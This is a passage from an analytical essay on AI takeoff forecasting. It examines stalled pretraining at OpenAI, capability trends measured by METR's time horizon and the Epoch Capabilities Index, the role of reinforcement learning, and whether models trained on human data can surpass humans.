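The remaining possibility is that OpenAI mostly stopped turning larger pretraining runs into products. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a broadly deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. That month, The Information reported that OpenAI was developing a model called Shallotpeat, partly to fix bugs in its pretraining. gw also cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time.

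These accounts fit the loss record well. A company that releases many products built on similar base models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o and o3, will have a nearly flat loss record whether or not the scaling law still holds.

OpenAI did finish its GPT-4.5 pretraining run, and the run did lower the loss, but the company could not afford to use the larger model widely. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with ten times the compute makes the model about 3.2 times larger and trains it on about 3.2 times as much data. Each token the model produces then costs roughly three times as much. This higher cost also applies during reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate many long attempts at each task. Smaller reasoning models were beating GPT-4.5 at mathematics, so spending additional money on post-training was a reasonable business decision.

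OpenAI probably both had technical failures and made a choice, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each contributed. gw treats the failure to scale as the default explanation but not a certain one, which seems about right. A failure to scale accounts for the flat stretch, GPT-4.5's position outside it, and the better results at other companies. Neither a bent scaling law nor a data shortage accounts for all three.

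### Which explanations would change a takeoff model

The explanations correspond to different kinds of diminishing returns, and they call for changes to different parts of a model like Davidson's.

| Explanation | Kind of diminishing returns | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The scaling law bent | Loss falls less than the law predicted | Widen the effective-compute gap |
| Data ran short | The same, until developers find more data | Add data as an input, or widen the gap for a time |
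| Larger runs failed | The developer did not scale up as planned | Delay the growth of training compute, then let it catch up |
| Larger models cost too much to use | Ordinary flattening, at a high price | Check the assumptions about spending |

Only a bend in the scaling law or a lasting data shortage would justify forecasting a permanently slower takeoff. The evidence for both is weak, so a forecaster in 2025 had reason to give some weight to a wider gap but little reason to make it the central case.

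A failure to scale can make takeoff start later but go faster, if developers then make up the lost growth. Suppose effective compute normally grows by half an order of magnitude a year, and every leading developer stalls for two years just before AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Takeoff then starts two years late. If the developers make up all the lost growth as soon as they reach the 20% point, they cross one of the four orders of magnitude in Davidson's gap almost at once. Without AI help, the other three take six years, whereas the whole gap would have taken eight. Full automation therefore arrives on the original date.

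Even this overstates what happened. Davidson's model follows only the world's largest training run, so a stall at OpenAI alone would barely affect it while Google and Anthropic were still improving their base models.

GPT-4.5's science score was almost 18 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, so its reception is poor evidence that loss can fall without useful ability improving. It looked weak mainly next to models that had gone through much more reinforcement learning. Among the open-weight models that Ivanov studied, ability also improved without lower loss. The capability score at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight reasoning models were improving overall. A takeoff model that measured capability by OpenAI's pretraining loss would have shown almost no AI progress from 2023 to 2025.

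## Why capability trends continued while pretraining stalled

Finished models improved quickly over those same years. Forecasters mostly track them with two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both began rising faster in 2024, even though the base models underneath OpenAI's products hardly changed until 2026.

### How the two measures work

The time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR collects tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times skilled people doing them. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

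P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as t increases, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half. With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, a model would complete 89% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human time, and the model itself might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

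Few models have taken all of the benchmarks that the ECI combines. Epoch AI solves this with item response theory, a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark at the same time:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model that scores 60% on a hard benchmark has a higher A than one that scores 60% on an easy benchmark. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a benchmark with a D of 140 and an s of 0.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score about 27% and GPT-5 about 73%. Nobody has worked out how much paid work a 20-point gain would automate, which limits how useful either measure is for modeling takeoff.

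### The trends through the slowdown

Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in the time horizon by 40% that October. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A second Epoch AI analysis found that the best ECI score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

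In METR's original data, published in March 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). It re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and estimated faster growth for recent years.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
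|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and a doubling time of 89 days multiplies it by about 17. But the two columns mostly cover the same models, so the difference between them comes largely from the choice of tasks. On the new tasks, METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

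METR updated its results in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new tests of public models, including much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgment. For example, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

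An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), had already found that the acceleration was uneven. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity, to each of four capability measures and tested how well each curve predicted the following six months. On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

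The fourth measure, scores on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. A single straight line fitted the scores best. In this benchmark, models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. They get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent training at this kind of setting. The benchmark has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the study could have missed a real change. Still, the result fits METR's findings on judgment. Progress sped up where developers could check answers automatically, and there is much less evidence that it sped up elsewhere.

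### How scores rose without lower loss

Automatic checking matters because developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The model is given a problem with a checkable answer, such as a maths question or a coding task with tests. It makes several attempts, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two of eight attempts are right, for example, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. Over many thousands of problems, the model learns habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or starting again when an approach fails.

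Pretraining loss doesn't measure any of this, and it wouldn't capture the benefits of longer reasoning either. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's post, chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

Inference scaling, which means using more compute when the model answers, is a second way to raise scores. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time. If a test suite can identify the correct attempt, the user gets most of that benefit without any change to the model. Longer reasoning has a similar effect within a single answer, since the model can find a mistake and backtrack.

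Reinforcement learning and inference scaling are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long answer well. Three METR researchers hypothesized in December 2026 that models differ in how efficiently they turn extra output tokens into better results. Techkoll reports that they think progress in this ability can raise benchmark scores while a base model's loss barely changes, because the ECI and METR's capability index don't limit how many tokens models can use.

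### GPT-4o and o3

GPT-4o and o3, which have nearly equal pretraining losses, are the clearest example because OpenAI released them only 11 months apart. Lorica gives them scores of 127 and 149, a gain of 22 points, while Epoch AI's table lists 128.8 and 147.1, a gain of about 18. Models without reasoning had been gaining six points a year, so even an 18-point gain would have taken them three years.

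METR's time horizon rose even more dramatically, from about five minutes for GPT-4o to about two hours for o3.

GPT-4.5 is a useful comparison because OpenAI put its extra compute into pretraining. The model scored 137.6 on the ECI, 11.4 points above the original GPT-4, with roughly ten times the pretraining compute. Some of that gain must have come from two years of better methods, since GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model released seven weeks later, scored almost the same. So the tenfold increase in pretraining compute added at most 11.4 points. If each further tenfold increase adds no more than that, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 was equivalent to at least 1.6 orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. That is within the range of one to three orders of magnitude that Davidson guessed in 2023 for letting models think longer.

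Earlier, scores had risen as loss fell. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, loss on OpenAI's own code fell from about 0.99 to 0.91, and the ECI rose by about seven points. At that rate, an 18-point gain would have required loss to fall by about another 0.2.

Anthropic had a similar experience. Its chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that large-scale reinforcement learning had brought big gains on the ECI and other measures with almost no change in loss, according to Techkoll.

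### Whether it was a one-time gain

Reinforcement learning began as a very small part of the training budget, so developers could expand it much faster than their total compute. Many forecasters expected progress to slow once reinforcement learning took up so much of the budget that this was no longer possible.

In a hypothetical example, this happens within 18 months. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1 unit of a 100-unit training budget, the budget grows fourfold a year, and the developer increases reinforcement learning tenfold every six months. After a year, reinforcement learning uses 100 of 400 units. Six months later it would need 1,000 units, but the whole budget would be only 800. From about then on, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the budget. If each tenfold increase had been adding a fixed number of points, progress would slow sharply.

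OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.2 are a fairly clean test, because their base models' loss barely changed. The scores below come from Epoch AI's table.

| Model | Release | ECI | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 23 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 10 |

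The first step was by far the fastest, which supports the idea of a one-time gain. But growth then settled at around 10 points a year, well above the old rate of 6, and had not fallen back by the end of 2025. The intervals between releases are short and each score is uncertain by a point or two, so the slowdown from 13 to 10 may be noise.

Progress across the industry as a whole did not slow. The best score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second period is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because OpenAI's pretraining loss had started to fall again by then. Better base models could have offset a declining contribution from reinforcement learning.

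Progress also sped up less than some had expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen reasonable arguments that greatly expanding reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was 138 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he reported that developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4, without any very large jump. He estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

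The blogger nostalgebraist makes a more detailed case in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, arguing that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI, whose models then made up most of the frontier. Anthropic's ECI trend also became about twice as steep, but not until late 2025. Each company's rate of progress doubled only once, and nostalgebraist suspects that both doublings came from scaling up reinforcement learning, which Anthropic did later. Other observers credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research.

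Epoch AI's table is broadly consistent with the timing. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and by about 21 points a year from then until Fable 5. However, Anthropic released its reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, months before the trend got steeper. The introduction of reinforcement learning therefore came too early to explain the change, so nostalgebraist's explanation has to be that its scale mattered. That is plausible, but AI help with research would produce much the same curve.

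If nostalgebraist is right, we should not infer from the two accelerations that progress will keep getting faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thinks part of the recent speed-up happened because AI progress became easier, for example through reinforcement learning, and not because companies put in more research effort. He takes this as slight evidence that research effort produces more progress than he had thought. But if progress became easier because of a temporary opportunity, a takeoff model should not assume that research effort will stay this productive.

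The evidence suggests that reasoning models brought a one-time jump in capabilities and then a faster trend. No one knows how long the faster trend can last without gains from pretraining, because pretraining recovered before anyone could find out.

### Whether rising inference cost explains it

Another sceptical view is that AI companies got the higher scores by spending more and more on each answer, which they can't keep doing. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this probably doesn't explain most recent progress. One reader of the post suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does.

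It makes sense to compare a model's cost with the human price because longer tasks are worth more. Suppose a model does a two-hour task for $5 and a person would charge $200. If the length of task it can do and its cost per task both grow eightfold in a year, the model costs $40 for a task worth $1,600, which is still 2.5% of the human price. If the cost grows sixteenfold instead, it reaches $80, or 5%. That growth would be unsustainable, but at that pace the model would take more than five years to become as expensive as the person.

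Prices of smaller models also count against the sceptics. GPT-5 nano scored 141.1 on the ECI, 3.5 points above GPT-4.5, and launched at $0.40 per million output tokens, whereas GPT-4.5 had cost $150. Even if GPT-5 nano used 100 times as many tokens per answer, it would still have been cheaper. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 beat o3 with far fewer output tokens, so longer answers do not explain that improvement.

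Higher inference spending explains some of the continued gains. The top scores often come from expensive settings such as GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored almost two points higher than GPT-5.2. But that is a small fraction of the 24.5 points OpenAI's models gained between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. It mattered more that models learned to make good use of long answers, an ability they keep when developers cut prices.

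### Objections to the time horizon

The time horizon depends on fairly few tasks, especially long ones. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take. It put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. METR acknowledged that the latest models could already do most of the tasks, so it had few left for distinguishing between them.

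*How to game the METR plot* argues that the older suite had very few tasks in the range of a few hours, and that many of those were cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results for tasks of two to four hours came from just six tasks. A developer could therefore lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests, even if the model got no better at ordinary software work.

The time people take to complete each task is also uncertain, but METR uses the average time of those who succeeded and treats it as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong author ErnestScribbler, redid the analysis with this uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time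 changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The growth rate of the time horizon is more reliable than its length, because an error that affects every task equally doesn't change the growth rate. If people needed 40% longer for all the tasks, every model's horizon would be 40% longer and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short for a typical professional, and the horizon has been growing faster than METR estimates.

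A more fundamental problem is that human time may not be a consistent measure of difficulty for AI. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (William Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and fits a flexible curve to results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost evenly outside that range. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

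This affects the comparison between GPT-4o, with a horizon of five minutes, and o3, with a horizon of two hours. The two are about 4.6 doublings apart, and more than half of those doublings fall in the stretch where tasks hardly get harder. It may also have exaggerated the acceleration in 2024, because the best models crossed that stretch between GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes.

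It can't account for all of the acceleration, because the time horizon kept growing quickly afterwards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, nine months later, the horizon doubled about every 113 days, which is slower than METR's 89 days but much faster than the long-run figure of 196 days. Growth in the ECI, which doesn't use human completion times, sped up by more than growth in the time horizon did. A modeller can be fairly confident that progress on checkable tasks accelerated, but much less confident about the exact doubling time.

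### What a takeoff modeller can infer

The steady trends don't show whether more pretraining would still have improved models, because they measure only the total gain from all sources. Suppose a model's score rises six points a year, entirely from pretraining, and two years later rises 14 points a year, entirely from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The trend has sped up, but pretraining could still add six points a year if a developer resumed scaling it.

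Further pretraining seems to have had considerable value, since GPT-4.5 was the highest-scoring model without reasoning when it came out. Ivanov's work on open-weight models also supports this, since only about half of their progress (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%) came without lower loss. However, he is unsure whether this split applies to the leading closed models, and OpenAI's models improved at more than half their usual pace with almost no change in loss.

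Better pretraining also makes reinforcement learning work better, so their contributions can't simply be added together. Raschka describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge and later training as what lets the model access it. Reinforcement learning can also only reward a right answer if the model produces one. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 6% chance of containing a success to learn from, but if a better base model solves it once in 20 attempts, the chance is about 96%. Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or mostly draws out existing ones is a separate dispute.

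A model like Davidson's should therefore at least include reinforcement learning and inference in effective compute, alongside pretraining, and let each input grow at its own rate and reach its own limits. If the frontier gains 14 points a year and Ivanov's split applies, reinforcement learning and other improvements made after pretraining supply about seven of them. A halt in those improvements would cut progress to about seven points a year if pretraining were still improving, and to almost nothing if it had stalled as well.

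## Can models trained on human data surpass humans without new training loops?

Base models learn from text that people wrote, and reinforcement learning starts from those models. Some researchers therefore expect AI's ability to level off near that of the people who wrote the text, unless models learn much more from their own attempts. If these researchers are right, the returns to pretraining will fall most sharply just as AI catches up with people.

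### The argument for a ceiling

Pretraining loss is lowest when a model gives every possible continuation the probability it has in human text. If 70% of the people who answer a question online make the same mistake and the rest get it right, a model that gives the mistake a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.61 on their answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 1.64, so training raises the probability it gives the mistake.

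Silver and Sutton (2025) make a broad version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They agree that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but they think it probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important subjects, because new theorems and technologies aren't in the existing data. They suggest that an AI trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People got past such ideas by running experiments, and an AI would need to do the same.

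They also apply the argument to reinforcement learning with human judges. If an expert scores an AI's proposals before anyone tries them, the AI can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. This ceiling is probably higher than it sounds, since people can often recognise a better answer than they could have produced. A doctor may see immediately that a diagnosis fits, even if they would never have thought of it.

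A ceiling near human level would slow progress at the stage where it speeds up in takeoff models. In the simplified version of Davidson's model used earlier, AI that can do 90% of the work makes progress ten times as fast, and getting from 90% to 100% takes half an order of magnitude of effective compute, or about 18 days. If the limits of imitation raised that requirement to five orders of magnitude, it would take six months. If more compute added no ability past 90%, AI would never reach 100% by this route, and further growth in effective compute would only allow more and faster copies of the same AI.

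### Prediction, averaging and combination

Predicting text can be much harder than writing it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the example of a list of numbers followed by their prime factors. A person can write "8,051 = 83 × 97" by multiplying 83 and 97, but a model that has seen "8,051 =" has to factor 8,051 to predict the rest. Reaching the lowest possible loss therefore requires abilities well beyond those of the people who wrote the text.

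Perfectly predicting human text would require abilities beyond those of humans, but that doesn't establish how close training will get to perfect prediction. Only a tiny share of tokens depend on these abilities, so learning them barely lowers the average loss, and flatter returns to pretraining could put them out of reach for a long time. Even a model that has learned them may answer questions as a typical person would, unless a prompt or later training elicits them.

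Averaging over many people is an easier way to beat them, because they make different mistakes. Suppose several chess players each find the best move in a position 60% of the time and otherwise choose different bad ones. A model trained on their games gives the best move a probability of about 0.6. A setting called temperature controls how the model chooses moves. At a temperature of 1, it chooses at random in proportion to its probabilities and plays only as well as the players did. Near 0, it almost always chooses the most likely move, which is the best one.

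Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this on games from the online chess site Lichess. They trained small Transformers to predict the moves in games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models never saw the ratings, the board or the rules. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against low levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Someone rated 1500 would normally score over 90% against someone rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, the advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where avoiding a blunder made a big difference.

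The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the games were not varied enough, and they did find less variety in that group's moves. A player rated 1000 may play much like a 1500 player who makes random errors, which a majority vote can correct. But the gap between 1500 and 2000 is not just random error. Nearly everyone rated 1500 fails to understand some of the same things, and a majority vote can't correct that. Zhang and colleagues state that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. Averaging seems to raise a model's maximum performance only once, and by a limited amount.

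A single model can also combine knowledge that no one person has. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this using facts about fictional people and places, which a model could not already know. They gave each simulated expert a partly false version of the facts and trained GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraphs generated from those versions. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right, the model still answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' errors were scattered, so the true answer was usually the most common one. When experts share misconceptions, a model can still do well if they write mostly about what they know, as lawyers write mostly about law.

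Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that need one fact from each of two experts. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, a model trained on both might name the birthplace of the company's founder, which neither expert could do alone. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, and people have examined very few of them. But in this kind of experiment, each fact is already known to at least one expert. Abreu and colleagues' framework does not cover the discovery of entirely new skills.

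### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go programs did discover new skills by playing against themselves. To build the first version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind started by training a neural network to imitate human experts, using 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*). DeepMind then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, rewarding it with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which made the moves from won games more likely. The new network beat the imitation network in over 80% of their games. AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a program that searched ahead through possible moves, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in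 March 2016.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero from random weights, using no human games. Before each move, the program searched 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by its network's estimates of good moves and likely winners. The search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choice and the actual winner, which made the next search stronger. The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0.

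"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" also describes a network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's that was trained to imitate human moves. It became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting experts' moves, yet AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting to train. This is some of the clearest evidence for an imitation ceiling.

| Program | How it learned | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
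| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games and AlphaGo Zero's algorithm | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Self-play only | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | Self-play only | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master learned partly from human games and beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human data did not keep it at human level. It lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, but it was already far better than any person. Language models also start from human data, so they are more like Master than Zero. Forecasters should therefore worry about a human-level ceiling only if the later training is too weak to exceed it.

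Later training worked well in Go because a program can score a finished game exactly and almost instantly, and because a copy of the player is always an opponent of about the right level to learn from. Most jobs have neither advantage. If each attempt at a business strategy took a month to judge, 4.9 million attempts would take about 400 years, even with 1,000 running at a time. The outcome would also depend partly on luck, and people would disagree about how good it was.

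Mathematics is closer to Go. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by working with proof-checking software. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For other subjects, they propose rewards based on measurable consequences, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. Many such measurements exist, but most arrive slowly and only roughly match what people want. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue the idea. According to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a post by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, it uses no pretraining and no human data. If this approach succeeded, the returns to pretraining would be largely irrelevant to takeoff.

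### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

For language models, the question is whether reinforcement learning teaches them to solve problems the base model could not, or makes them more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, mainly on maths, and ran similar tests on code and visual reasoning.

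The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Two made-up problems show how this can happen:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance per attempt | 20% | 80% |
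| Problem B, chance per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 40% |
| Average pass@128 | 96% | 50% |

Training makes the model much more likely to solve A but eliminates the unusual approach that sometimes solved B. Something similar happened with AlphaGo. The network trained on human games was better at suggesting moves to the search than the stronger self-play network, presumably because people consider a wider variety of promising moves.

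A model given enough attempts may guess some answers correctly, which would inflate its pass@k score. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on very hard problems. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems from one benchmark, and the trained model had done so for 23 of the 25 it had solved. Guessing is also nearly impossible in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests. In 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues responded with a stricter version of pass@k that used another AI model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. By that measure, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model on competition maths even with many attempts.

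Other replies changed the training. In ProRL (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. Pass@k did not improve on some maths tasks, where the starting model was already strong. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model individual operations on strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model then solved problems that combined more than two, which ordinary training on correct solutions did not enable it to do. These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can build new skills out of old ones if it runs long enough on hard enough problems. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time and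 called for longer training and more interaction with an environment.

The distinction between new and more reliable abilities is also partly a matter of degree. Even a model that picks words at random would eventually write a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, and AlphaGo Zero's first random network could in principle have played a perfect game. If training raises the chance of success from one in a billion to one in two, the model has for every practical purpose gained a new ability. Smaller gains also matter. If a job has 20 steps that must all go right, raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises the share of jobs it finishes from 12% to 82%. Reinforcement learning could therefore carry AI from 20% to 100% automation without teaching it to do anything its base model never did. But greater reliability alone can't as easily explain how AI would go far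 beyond people.

### The mathematics of 2026

The best test is on problems that nobody had solved. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed positive δ. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. The model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed positive δ and infinitely many values of n, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

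A model whose training started with human text succeeded where specialists had failed for almost 80 years. It seems to have done this largely by combining existing knowledge. Erdős's construction uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries. Algebraic number theorists already knew the tools it used but had not expected them to matter for a question about distances in a plane.

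The model's persistence also helped. Even the shortened version of its reasoning runs to more than 75,000 words, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (南, 2026). The report cites Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, as saying that the model kept exploring approaches that people would have thought not worth more of their time. An AI with human-level insight, very broad knowledge and unlimited patience might do a lot of original mathematics before it needed any deeper advantage over people.

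OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) presents ten results beyond the disproof that solve or make substantial progress on long-standing open problems, in fields from high-dimensional geometry to group theory.

OpenAI has published little about how it trained the model behind the disproof, and its announcement doesn't specify the training data, the amount of reinforcement learning or the kinds of reward. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics and had no added system for searching through proof strategies. It tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, including this one. Because it is a reasoning model, it almost certainly learned from its own attempts at problems whose answers can be checked.

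The result therefore refutes the claim that AI needs a future training method to surpass people at even one task. It doesn't show that imitation alone is enough, because nobody has published how often the base model would have found the proof. It also comes from a field where answers can be checked during training and by users, unlike the judgment-heavy tasks that METR found models do poorly.

### Learning from attempts and doing AI research

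A model can learn from its own attempts without doing AI research, but the two are easily confused. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord describes how a company might apply AlphaGo Zero's method to a language model. The company would let the model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeat the process with the new model. Ord says this might plateau quickly, take too many steps or require ever larger models. He writes that if it worked, it would arguably be a form of recursive self-improvement.

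That term usually suggests an AI that redesigns itself, which AlphaGo Zero never did. People wrote its training algorithm, and the program followed it until it stopped improving after about 40 days. AI that does AI research would change the algorithm, or the data and experiments behind it. It could do this without superhuman ability, because a company can run many fast copies of a competent researcher. Those copies could work on the ceiling on imitation, and one of them might find a training method that removes it. So even if the ceiling holds for every existing model, it might delay takeoff only briefly.

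### How fast progress would be past human level

Redwood Research expects six tenfold increases in effective compute in the first year after AI research is automated. By its guess about the value of each increase, the six together would give about 730 times as many AI copies, each 3.8 times as fast and 7.2 standard deviations better. A hard ceiling on quality would remove only the last of these gains. The AI workforce would still be enormous and would speed up research wherever more workers help, but problems that need better ideas than people have would remain about as hard as before.

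If reinforcement learning takes models past human level only on tasks whose answers are easy to check, progress beyond that level will be very uneven. If such tasks take up 60% of the time spent on AI research and the rest takes as long as before, research can go at most 2.5 times as fast, however good AI becomes at those tasks. Most of the further speed-up would have to come from making more of the work easy to check.

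If models can learn just as well from slow and noisy results, progress may look more like it did in Go. Programs took decades to improve from weak amateur play to professional strength, but AlphaGo Zero "blasted through" the human level, Ord told 80,000 Hours. Even then, the pace would depend on how long each attempt takes to judge. Returns to pretraining would hardly matter once the base model was good enough to succeed occasionally.

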